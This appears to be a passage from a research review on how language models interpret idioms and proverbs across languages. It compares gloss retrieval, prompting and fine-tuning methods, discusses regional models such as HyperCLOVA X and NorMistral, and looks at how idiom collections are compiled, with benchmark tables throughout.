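Detecting figurative language is harder in conversation because it is rare. In Jhamtani and colleagues' sample, about 22 of every 1,000 utterances were figurative. A detector with a 7.4% error rate would find about 20 of them but also flag 72 of the other 978, so nearly four out of five flags would be false. Most everyday messages should be easier to dismiss than IdiomX's literal sentences, which were written to contain the words of an idiom, but even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false flags when most messages are literal. This is a good reason to put a gloss beside the user's words instead of replacing them.

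### Fetching a gloss

Once the agent has a phrase, it needs to find the matching entry in a collection. Sharara and Abi Akl do this in stages.

1. A model turns the phrase and every entry into embeddings, and the system finds the entries closest to the phrase.
2. A second search looks for entries that share words with the phrase, and the system combines the two lists.
3. A reranker, a model that reads the phrase together with each candidate, puts the best match first.

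They tested this on two tasks. In one, the system receives a sentence and must find the idiom it expresses. In the other, it receives an idiom, alone or in a sentence, and must find the meaning. The table shows how often the right entry came first, as a share of all cases.

| Task | Embeddings only | With word search | With reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the idiom | 64.0% | 76.1% | 88.5% |
| Find the meaning | 35.5% | 65.9% | 67.4% |

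Word search helped a lot in both tasks, partly because the input often contains the idiom itself. For example, "Finally broke the ice" should lead to "break the ice". The first task is therefore closer to looking up a phrase than to thinking of one that fits the situation. Shared words can also mislead the system. Given "bone apple tea", a joke misspelling of "bon appétit", it returned "throw a bone to" even though the correct phrase was also in the sentence.

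The scores for finding a meaning are a bigger problem for an agent. The right meaning was among the top five candidates only 71.6% of the time, and perfect ranking of those five would add just four points, although Sharara and Abi Akl suggest that ranking is the main difficulty. Some of the answers counted as wrong would still be useful, such as "reveal confidential information" when the expected meaning was "reveal gossip". Others would mislead the agent.

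Searching across languages was harder still. Given an Arabic sentence, a general-purpose multilingual model ranked the right English idiom first only 19.1% of the time. Training it on matching examples raised this to 57.8%, with the right idiom ranked second to fifth another 18.3% of the time. The same idioms appeared in training and testing, though in different sentences, so the system would probably do worse on idioms that weren't in its training data.

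Many family sayings and dialect proverbs aren't in any collection, so a search that always returns its closest match will produce a wrong gloss for them. In the Arabic test, matches with higher similarity scores were more often correct, so an agent could set a minimum score and add nothing to the prompt when no entry reaches it.

### What a gloss adds

Fetching glosses for language models goes back at least to IdiomKB, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) presented in *Translate Meanings, Not Just Words*. Dictionaries were too small or lacked meanings in the target language, so the researchers had ChatGPT write the glosses. IdiomKB covers 3,990 English, 8,643 Chinese and 270 Japanese idioms, each with a meaning in all three languages. Human raters gave a sample of the glosses an average score of 2.92 out of 3.

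The prompt explains what the idiom means, asks the model to use that knowledge, and then gives the sentence to translate. One Chinese idiom describes eating next year's grain this year. A small version of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had to translate a warning that rich economies can't do this for ever. Without an explanation of the idiom, it wrote that a country can't "subsist on rice porridge". With the explanation, it wrote that these economies can't "live off tomorrow's food", which keeps the point and some of the image.

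GPT-4 scored how well translations of 500 sentences in each direction conveyed the idiom, on a scale of 1 to 3. Each arrow runs from the score without a gloss to the score with one.

| Model | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | Japanese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT 6.7B | 1.66 → 2.08 | 1.50 → 1.99 | 1.34 → 1.64 |
| Alpaca 7B | 1.54 → 2.12 | 1.11 → 1.46 | 1.23 → 1.57 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 2.11 → 2.21 | 2.08 → 2.17 | 1.22 → 1.54 |
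| ChatGPT | 2.74 → 2.82 | 2.62 → 2.71 | 2.52 → 2.61 |
| GPT-4 | 2.73 → 2.86 | 2.73 → 2.83 | 2.63 → 2.69 |

Every score rose, but the two strongest models gained only 0.06 to 0.13, partly because they had little room to improve. All five models are now very old.

Li and colleagues also had the small models write their own glosses before translating. InstructGPT's Chinese-to-English score rose only from 1.66 to 1.69 with its own glosses, but to 2.08 with ChatGPT's. So the benefit came almost entirely from the information in the gloss, not from the added step of writing one.

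Kim and colleagues later criticised IdiomKB for relying on unverified glosses, and tested glosses from their own dictionary-based collection. They ran Qwen2.5-32B and Aya-Expanse-32B on about 1,000 to 1,400 Korean or Turkish idioms that each model had consistently misunderstood. The models wrote clearly better example sentences for an idiom when given its gloss. In translation into English, dictionary glosses led to better results than glosses written by GPT-4o, but by a smaller margin.

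The improvement in the example sentences is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o judged how well each sentence conveyed the gloss the model had just read. A model could therefore do well by working the definition into its sentence. The translation result is better evidence, because both versions had a gloss and differed only in its source. The researchers also chose idioms that the models had misunderstood, where the benefit was likely to be greatest. The benefit can disappear with better-known expressions, and Wang and colleagues saw no notable improvement when they added explanations to proverbs in conversation.

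Both teams told the model which phrase was the idiom and gave it the matching gloss, so their results leave out the mistakes of detection and search. A short calculation shows how much those mistakes matter. Let a be a model's accuracy without a gloss, g its accuracy with the right gloss, w its accuracy with a wrong one, and r the share of fetched glosses that are right. Fetching glosses helps only if

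r × g + (1 − r) × w > a

On MIDI, GPT-5.2 interpreted about 91% of figurative uses correctly without a gloss and 96% with the right one. If every wrong gloss caused an error (w = 0), at least 95% of the fetched glosses would have to be right to improve its accuracy. If it still interpreted about 45% of uses correctly when given a wrong gloss (w ≈ 0.45), the minimum would be about 90%. A weaker model that interpreted 50% of expressions correctly without a gloss and 90% with the right one would improve once 56% of the glosses were right, even if every wrong one caused an error. A search that finds the right meaning 67% of the time would therefore make the weaker model more accurate and GPT-5.2 less accurate.

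An agent built on a strong model should therefore look up only expressions it doesn't know well. It also needs permission to reject a gloss that doesn't fit the conversation, which would raise w.

### Reasoning, invented dialogues and worked examples

Other prompting methods add no facts about the expression. Khoshtab and colleagues compared several of them on similes in eight languages and proverbs in seven. The table gives each model's average accuracy when it answered directly and when it explained its reasoning first.

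| Model | Similes, direct | Similes, step by step | Proverbs, direct | Proverbs, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 53.5% | 58.6% | 83.7% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 69.0% | 71.1% | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 61.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.9% | 73.9% | 91.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.3% | 68.8% | 82.1% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.7% | 78.8% | 91.1% | 91.6% |
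| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 76.9% | 77.8% | 92.3% | 91.3% |

Step-by-step reasoning improved every model's performance on similes, with GPT-4o mini gaining 16 points. On proverbs, it produced only small gains and losses. A plausible reason is that reasoning can't supply a proverb's agreed meaning if the model has never learned it.

However, the step-by-step prompt also contained a worked example, and the direct prompt had none. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 74% to 92% even on English similes, which it surely already understood. The example probably helped by clarifying the task, since the instructions asked for a 0 or 1 but explained little. In Kim and colleagues' tests, step-by-step instructions without an example often made Qwen2.5 perform worse.

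The same problem affects the test of simulated dialogue, in which the model first invents a conversation that uses the simile and then says what the simile means. On similes translated into English, GPT-3.5 averaged about 71% with this method and 76% with step-by-step reasoning, but only the step-by-step prompt had an example. The difference was largest for Kannada similes, with 54% for simulated dialogue and 71% for step-by-step reasoning. For Sundanese similes, simulated dialogue did slightly better.

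Invented dialogue also reinforces the model's own mistakes, which is a more serious weakness. A real conversation contains evidence about what the speaker meant, but a model that treats neem as sweet will invent a conversation about delicious food.

Translating the question into English helped GPT-3.5 considerably with similes. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a stronger model, did better with similes in the original Indonesian, Persian and Sundanese, and slightly better with proverbs in the original language. Translation makes the words easier for a weak model to interpret, but it can remove the wording that a stronger model would use to recognise a proverb.

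Studies appear to disagree on whether worked examples in the prompt help. In *Beyond Literal Meaning* (Thmer, Al-Laith and Shoaib, 2026), examples significantly improved all seven models' explanations of Yemeni proverbs. Common mistakes were reading a proverb too literally and missing its cultural meaning. In VIVID, however, three examples made GPT-4o worse at explaining Vietnamese sayings.

Imitation could explain both results, since examples mainly show a model what kind of answer the researchers want, as they did in the Moroccan translation test. Figurative examples teach the model to look for a lesson. This helps when the next proverb is also figurative and the model would otherwise have explained it literally. But when the next saying is plain advice about choosing a buffalo, the model invents a lesson. A developer could reduce the risk by including a literal saying among the examples,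 along with one whose tone is mocking instead of wise.

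## Supplying cultural knowledge by training

A gloss in the prompt helps with one message, and only if the system finds the right gloss. Training changes the model itself, so the model can draw on a saying's meaning whenever a user quotes it. But a developer can't easily find or remove a wrong meaning that a model has learned, whereas they can correct a wrong entry in a collection in a minute.

Developers have four main ways to train a model on a community's knowledge:

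- include more of the community's own text in the initial training;
- fine-tune an existing model on a small, chosen set of examples, such as questions about customs or proverbs with explanations;
- train a small add-on module for each culture and leave the rest of the model alone;
- build a model for one language or region, usually by combining several of these.

### Local text and translated text

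Many languages have too little text for initial training, so developers sometimes add machine-translated English text. For *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages and trained small models on the translations. On standard tests in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, translated text worked about 15% better than the same amount of text from websites in those languages.

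The result was the opposite for Norwegian idioms. The researchers trained four models of the same design, two on Norwegian web text and two on translations, and had them complete Norwegian idioms. Both models trained on Norwegian web text did better than the other two throughout training. They also did better on quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster, and both results held for each of the country's two written standards.

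A translated page can be good Norwegian and still contain few Norwegian idioms, because nothing in the English prompted their use. Translation may not be the only cause, since the English pages had passed a quality filter that favours formal, factual writing over speech and dialect, and so probably contained fewer idioms of any kind. The models had only 2.15 billion parameters, and Idahl and colleagues trained each one only once. Completing idioms also tests recall more than understanding.

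### An early dialogue model trained on idioms

Dialogue models have been fine-tuned on idioms since at least 2022, when Adewumi, Liwicki and Liwicki published *Vector Representations of Idioms in Conversational Systems*. They started with a version of DialoGPT, an early dialogue model, that had already learned from conversations about hotels, trains and restaurants, and trained a copy of it further on about 20,000 English examples covering 1,197 idioms. Three people then compared the two models' replies to 32 prompts containing idioms. The idiom-trained model gave the more fitting reply to 23 prompts (71.9%). If the models had been equally good, a split at least this uneven would have occurred only about 2% of the time.

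A "more fitting" reply could still be a poor one, however. The idiom-trained model replied "the whole caboodle" to a remark about somebody who was sulking and "sounding like a broken record". The training examples were separate sentences from books and websites, and the researchers treated sentences about the same idiom as if they were turns in a conversation. The model seems to have learned to answer one idiom with another.

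The extra training made the model's replies seem less human-like in a second test, in which half of the prompts contained idioms and half were ordinary travel enquiries. Most raters found 39% of the idiom-trained model's replies human-like, compared with 63% of the original's.

### Small add-on modules

Changing every number in a large model is expensive, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores much of what it has learned in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each table W unchanged and trains two much thinner tables, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

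W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

Here r is the width of the thin tables and α controls how strongly they affect the result. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 4, B and A together contain 32,768, or about 0.2% as many.

Because the module is separate, a developer could keep one for each culture and switch between them. Researchers have trained such modules and have also fine-tuned models on large sets of cultural instructions. But according to Attia, Diab and Solorio, this work targeted cultural knowledge, not figurative language. With separate modules, the agent would have to decide which culture applies, and it might need two modules in one conversation with a bakery trainee from Manchester who has Egyptian parents.

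### Does learning about a culture help with its sayings?

People who know a culture well usually understand its sayings too. Attia, Diab and Solorio tested whether the same is true of language models. They used LoRA to fine-tune four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. ALLaM and Fanar were built mainly for Arabic, while Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 are multilingual.

The study used six Arabic datasets, four for training and three for testing, with one collection of proverbs split between the two. Two of the training sets, ArabCulture and Palm, cover customs and daily life. The researchers removed the proverbs from Palm to keep them out of the cultural training. Of the other two training sets, one contains proverbs and the other contains poems, both with explanations. The researchers trained each model on a single set, making three passes through 1,000 examples, or 800 for the proverbs.

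As a control, the researchers also trained each model on 980 questions about Arabic language and grammar. They then tested the models on Egyptian idioms from Kinayat, proverbs from across the Arab world, and questions about Arab culture. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the four models, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals where the study reports them.

| Training data | Egyptian idioms | Arabic proverbs | Cultural questions |
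|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | +2.3 (0.4 to 4.3) | +1.0 (−0.6 to 2.6) | 0.0 (−1.5 to 1.5) |
| Proverbs | +1.8 | 0.0 | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) |
| Culture (ArabCulture) | +0.8 (−1.2 to 2.7) | −0.1 (−1.6 to 1.4) | −0.4 |
| Culture (Palm) | +1.2 (−1.0 to 3.4) | −0.5 (−2.1 to 1.2) | +0.3 |
| General Arabic (control) | −2.4 | −0.8 | +2.4 |

Only the effect of poetry on idioms has an interval that excludes zero. Attia, Diab and Solorio suggest that explaining poems makes a model more sensitive to non-literal meaning in general. But the effect is an average, and the models differed widely. Llama, which started with the lowest score, gained 6.9 points, while Qwen gained 2.0, Fanar gained 1.6 and ALLaM lost 1.1.

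Cultural training did not reliably improve average scores on either idioms or proverbs, and it lowered the proverb scores of both Arabic-centred models. After training on Palm, ALLaM fell from 89.9% to 86.2% and Fanar from 89.1% to 86.0%. Training on ArabCulture also lowered both scores, but only by about a point, which could easily be chance. The two multilingual models improved slightly on proverbs after training on either dataset.

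The researchers think that ALLaM and Fanar had already learned most of the material, so training them on a small, narrow set of examples mainly disrupted that knowledge. Other runs with ALLaM support this. When the researchers trained it on Palm with much smaller adjustments at each step, it scored 87.4% on the proverbs, which was still below its original score. With much larger adjustments, it scored 81.8%.

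### What the control was for

Training also exposed every model in the experiment to Arabic and to the format of the exercises. Without a control, an improvement after training on poems could come from more exposure to Arabic. If general Arabic training doesn't produce the same gain, the poems probably caused it. Attia, Diab and Solorio draw this conclusion because the control models' idiom scores fell.

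However, the models appear to have been tested on different questions. The original and poetry-trained models were tested on 150 idioms. Control-model scores such as 80.31% are impossible on 150 questions, but that figure matches 261 correct answers out of 325. The control models apparently took the full Kinayat test, while the 150 are probably its more familiar idioms. In their earlier study, Attia and colleagues found that average scores were 2.2 points lower on the full set. That is almost as much as the control models' apparent loss of 2.4 points, so the loss may have nothing to do with their training.

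All the models answered the same 198 proverb questions, so the control is more useful here. Training on poetry raised the average score by 1.0 point, while training on general Arabic lowered it by 0.8. This fits the researchers' suggestion, but they give no confidence interval for the difference.

General Arabic training, the control, improved all four models' scores on the cultural questions, by an average of 2.4 points, while training on cultural material changed the average by less than half a point. The researchers suspect that weak Arabic limited the models' scores on this test more than gaps in their knowledge of customs did. However, the 2.4-point gain is only about four questions out of 180.

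### What the intervals allow

The interval for poetry and idioms runs from 0.4 to 4.3 points, or from less than one to about six extra correct answers on a test of 150 idioms. For training on Palm, it runs from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 3.4. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit from this amount of cultural training unlikely, but does not rule out a gain as big as the one from poetry.

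The poetry result could also be luck. The study reports eight average effects with confidence intervals. If none of the training had worked and the eight tests were independent, there would be about a 16% chance that at least one effect looked this convincing. Single runs are even less reliable. Of the 72 tested, 5 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 4. The researchers also calculated the intervals by resampling the test questions, so the intervals don't cover how much the scores would vary if the models were trained again.

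When the researchers used all 6,984 poems instead of 1,000, the average improvement on idioms shrank to about 0.3 points, going by the scores they report. Llama, which had gained the most from the smaller set, scored slightly lower than it had before the poetry training.

None of this settles what large-scale training can do. If each example contained 300 tokens, a thousand examples would contain 300,000, while each of the Norwegian models was trained on 100 billion, more than 300,000 times as many. A model is unlikely to learn from a thousand poems that "a bean doesn't get wet in his mouth" means he can't keep a secret. Training on a thousand examples can teach a model to look for a hidden meaning, but to learn what an idiom means, the model needs to see people use or explain it. The researchers also did not test larger models or fine-tuning that changes all of a model's parameters.

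### The same proverbs in other languages

Alomair, Alsubaie and colleagues (2026) used a better-matched control in *Wisdom in Unity*. They trained five models to label proverbs as figurative or literal. They added either 300 English proverbs or 300 translations into six other languages to the same core training data, then tested the models on proverbs in languages other than English. Since both sets were the same size, any difference in results should come from the languages.

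The models scored an average of 3.3 points out of 100 higher with the translations than with the English proverbs. Both average scores were low, at about 46 and 43, given that labelling everything the same way would score about 33. Two of the five models, XLM-R Large and Aya Expanse 8B, did better with no additions.

When the researchers used all their translations, the gains were largest for proverbs that require cultural knowledge. This would be the most useful result for a dialogue agent, but it depends on mostly automatic labels. When people checked 149 proverbs, they disagreed with the "culture-specific" label 18% of the time. Of the 83 proverbs people labelled from scratch, only 6% were culture-specific, so a program that never used the label would probably have made fewer mistakes. The task is also limited, because a model can recognise that a proverb is figurative without knowing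 what it means.

### Regional and global models

Developers in many countries build models for their own languages. *Benchmarking Korean Idiom Understanding* (Wang, Park and Kim, 2025) compared one of these, HyperCLOVA X from the South Korean company Naver, with five OpenAI models. The test, KIM Bench, has 1,175 Korean idioms, each with five possible meanings to choose from.

The Korean idiom "to eat seaweed soup" means to fail an exam or lose a job, which nobody could work out from the words alone. According to Wang, Park and Kim, the idiom goes back to 1907, when the Japanese authorities disbanded the Korean army. The Korean word for "disbandment", *haesan*, sounds the same as a word for childbirth, after which Korean women traditionally eat seaweed soup.

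The researchers asked each question in two ways, once directly and once with an instruction to think step by step.

| Model | Direct question | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X | 90.4% | 83.8% |
| o1 | 89.0% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| o3-mini | 86.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | 81.5% |
| o1-mini | 70.6% | 73.1% |

HyperCLOVA X did best on the direct questions and came close to the 91.3% that 20 native speakers averaged on a sample of 50. Wang, Park and Kim credit its Korean training data. But it led o1 by only 16 questions, and with the step-by-step instruction it fell behind GPT-4o. That instruction told the models to think in steps but output only a letter, so GPT-4o and HyperCLOVA X had nowhere to write their reasoning. The companies also haven't said how large most of these models are, so the comparison can't separate the effect of Korean data from that of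 size.

*NorEval* (2025) allows a fairer comparison, because some of its Norwegian models started out as global ones. On tests of Norwegian grammar, punctuation and idioms, Mistral 7B scored 23.4 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. NorMistral 7B, which is Mistral 7B trained further on Norwegian text, scored 59.2. Another Norwegian model built from Mistral 7B scored 47.2, so the choice of text or training method matters too. On idiom completion alone, NorMistral 7B came second of the 19 models, behind the Nordic model GPT-SW3 6.7B.

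Training models to follow instructions seemed to undo this. The instruction-tuned version of NorMistral 7B did no better than guessing on idioms. But when the researchers read 25 idiom answers from instruction-tuned models, they found only one that simply gave the wrong ending. Ten were in the wrong language, often English, Swedish or Danish, and seven misunderstood the task. The models may therefore still have known many of the idioms, although a reply in Swedish would not help a Norwegian user much.

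Korean models also tend to do better in Korean than global models of similar size. On the dialogue completion test described earlier, Exaone 3.5 7.8B beat Llama 3.1 8B in Korean but scored almost the same in English. In *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a newer Naver model scored 75% on a test of Korean language and culture, compared with 63% for a 38-billion-parameter global model. The same table gives two scores for Qwen3-VL 32B, 62% and 72%, so the Naver model's advantage over it could be as small as three points.

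A regional model can sometimes match a much larger global one. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) reports that a Polish model with 11 billion parameters scored 71.8% on 600 questions about Polish language and culture, while DeepSeek-V3, with 685 billion, scored 71.0%, a difference of five questions. *Evaluating Polish linguistic and cultural competency in large language models* (2025), which introduced the test, found that commercial models were well ahead of open ones and that the best model answered about 80% of the questions correctly.

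*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) provides the newest comparison. Solar Open 2 averaged 85.4 on a set of Korean tests, compared with 84.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 80.8 for GPT-5.4 mini and 69.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a blind comparison of 835 conversation turns in Korean, judges preferred Solar's reply 44% of the time and DeepSeek's 27%. The differences were largest in honesty, safety and contested Korean issues, where a model can write fluent Korean and still answer from a foreign point of view.

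These Polish and Korean tests mostly cover facts, customs and general ability, so they are only indirect evidence about proverbs. The global models in the Solar comparison are also their companies' smaller, faster ones. Regional training clearly helps when the models are similar in size, but none of these comparisons includes the strongest global models of late 2026.

### Who supplies the sayings

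Large collections of sayings tend to come from institutions. For *To What Extent Do Large Language Models Understand Bangla Idioms?*, Akter, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) gathered 10,822 idioms from school textbooks, newspapers, Wikipedia and online word lists, and the native speakers on the team checked the entries. Wang, Park and Kim took their Korean idioms from two databases run by the national language institute, one of which accepts public contributions. Specialists in Korean Studies then confirmed that people still use the idioms.

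These sources are sensible, but each leaves something out. Textbooks contain the idioms that teachers want children to learn, so they probably have less slang and fewer insults. A specialist who removes uncommon idioms may remove some that people in a single region use every day. The web text behind machine-translated training data has a similar bias against speech and dialect. A model trained on such material may understand a schoolteacher in the capital better than a farmer in the provinces, and a test drawn from the same sources wouldn't reveal the problem.

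A collection can also reduce a saying to a single meaning. About a quarter of the Bangla idioms have more than one, and one has 16. When Akter and colleagues asked models to choose an idiom's meaning from four options, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 76% of the time. Its score fell to 55% when several options could be correct and it had to find them all, and GPT-OSS 120B's fell from 63% to 24%. Finding every correct option is harder for anyone, but it would be especially hard for a model that had learned only one definition per idiom.

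Recording more about each saying would help. *When Words Don't Mean What They Say* (Sakhawat, Parveen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,361 Bengali idioms with 19 kinds of information for each, including cultural and religious meaning. Experts agreed on the categories through discussion, which makes the data consistent, but a developer who trains on it also needs to know where speakers disagree. If Hindus and Muslims, or people in Dhaka and Kolkata, understand an idiom differently, a single agreed entry would teach the model that one group is right.

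Including a country in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will understand its sayings. Both of the cultural datasets in the Arabic experiment cover Algeria, Sudan and Libya, yet the models worsened most on proverbs from those three countries. They improved most on proverbs from Mauritania, which is not in ArabCulture. These results are fragile because there are only about ten proverbs per country, and a single Algerian proverb accounts for 12 of Algeria's 21 losses. Each country also has only a few dozen training examples, since a thousand examples are spread over 13 or 22 countries.
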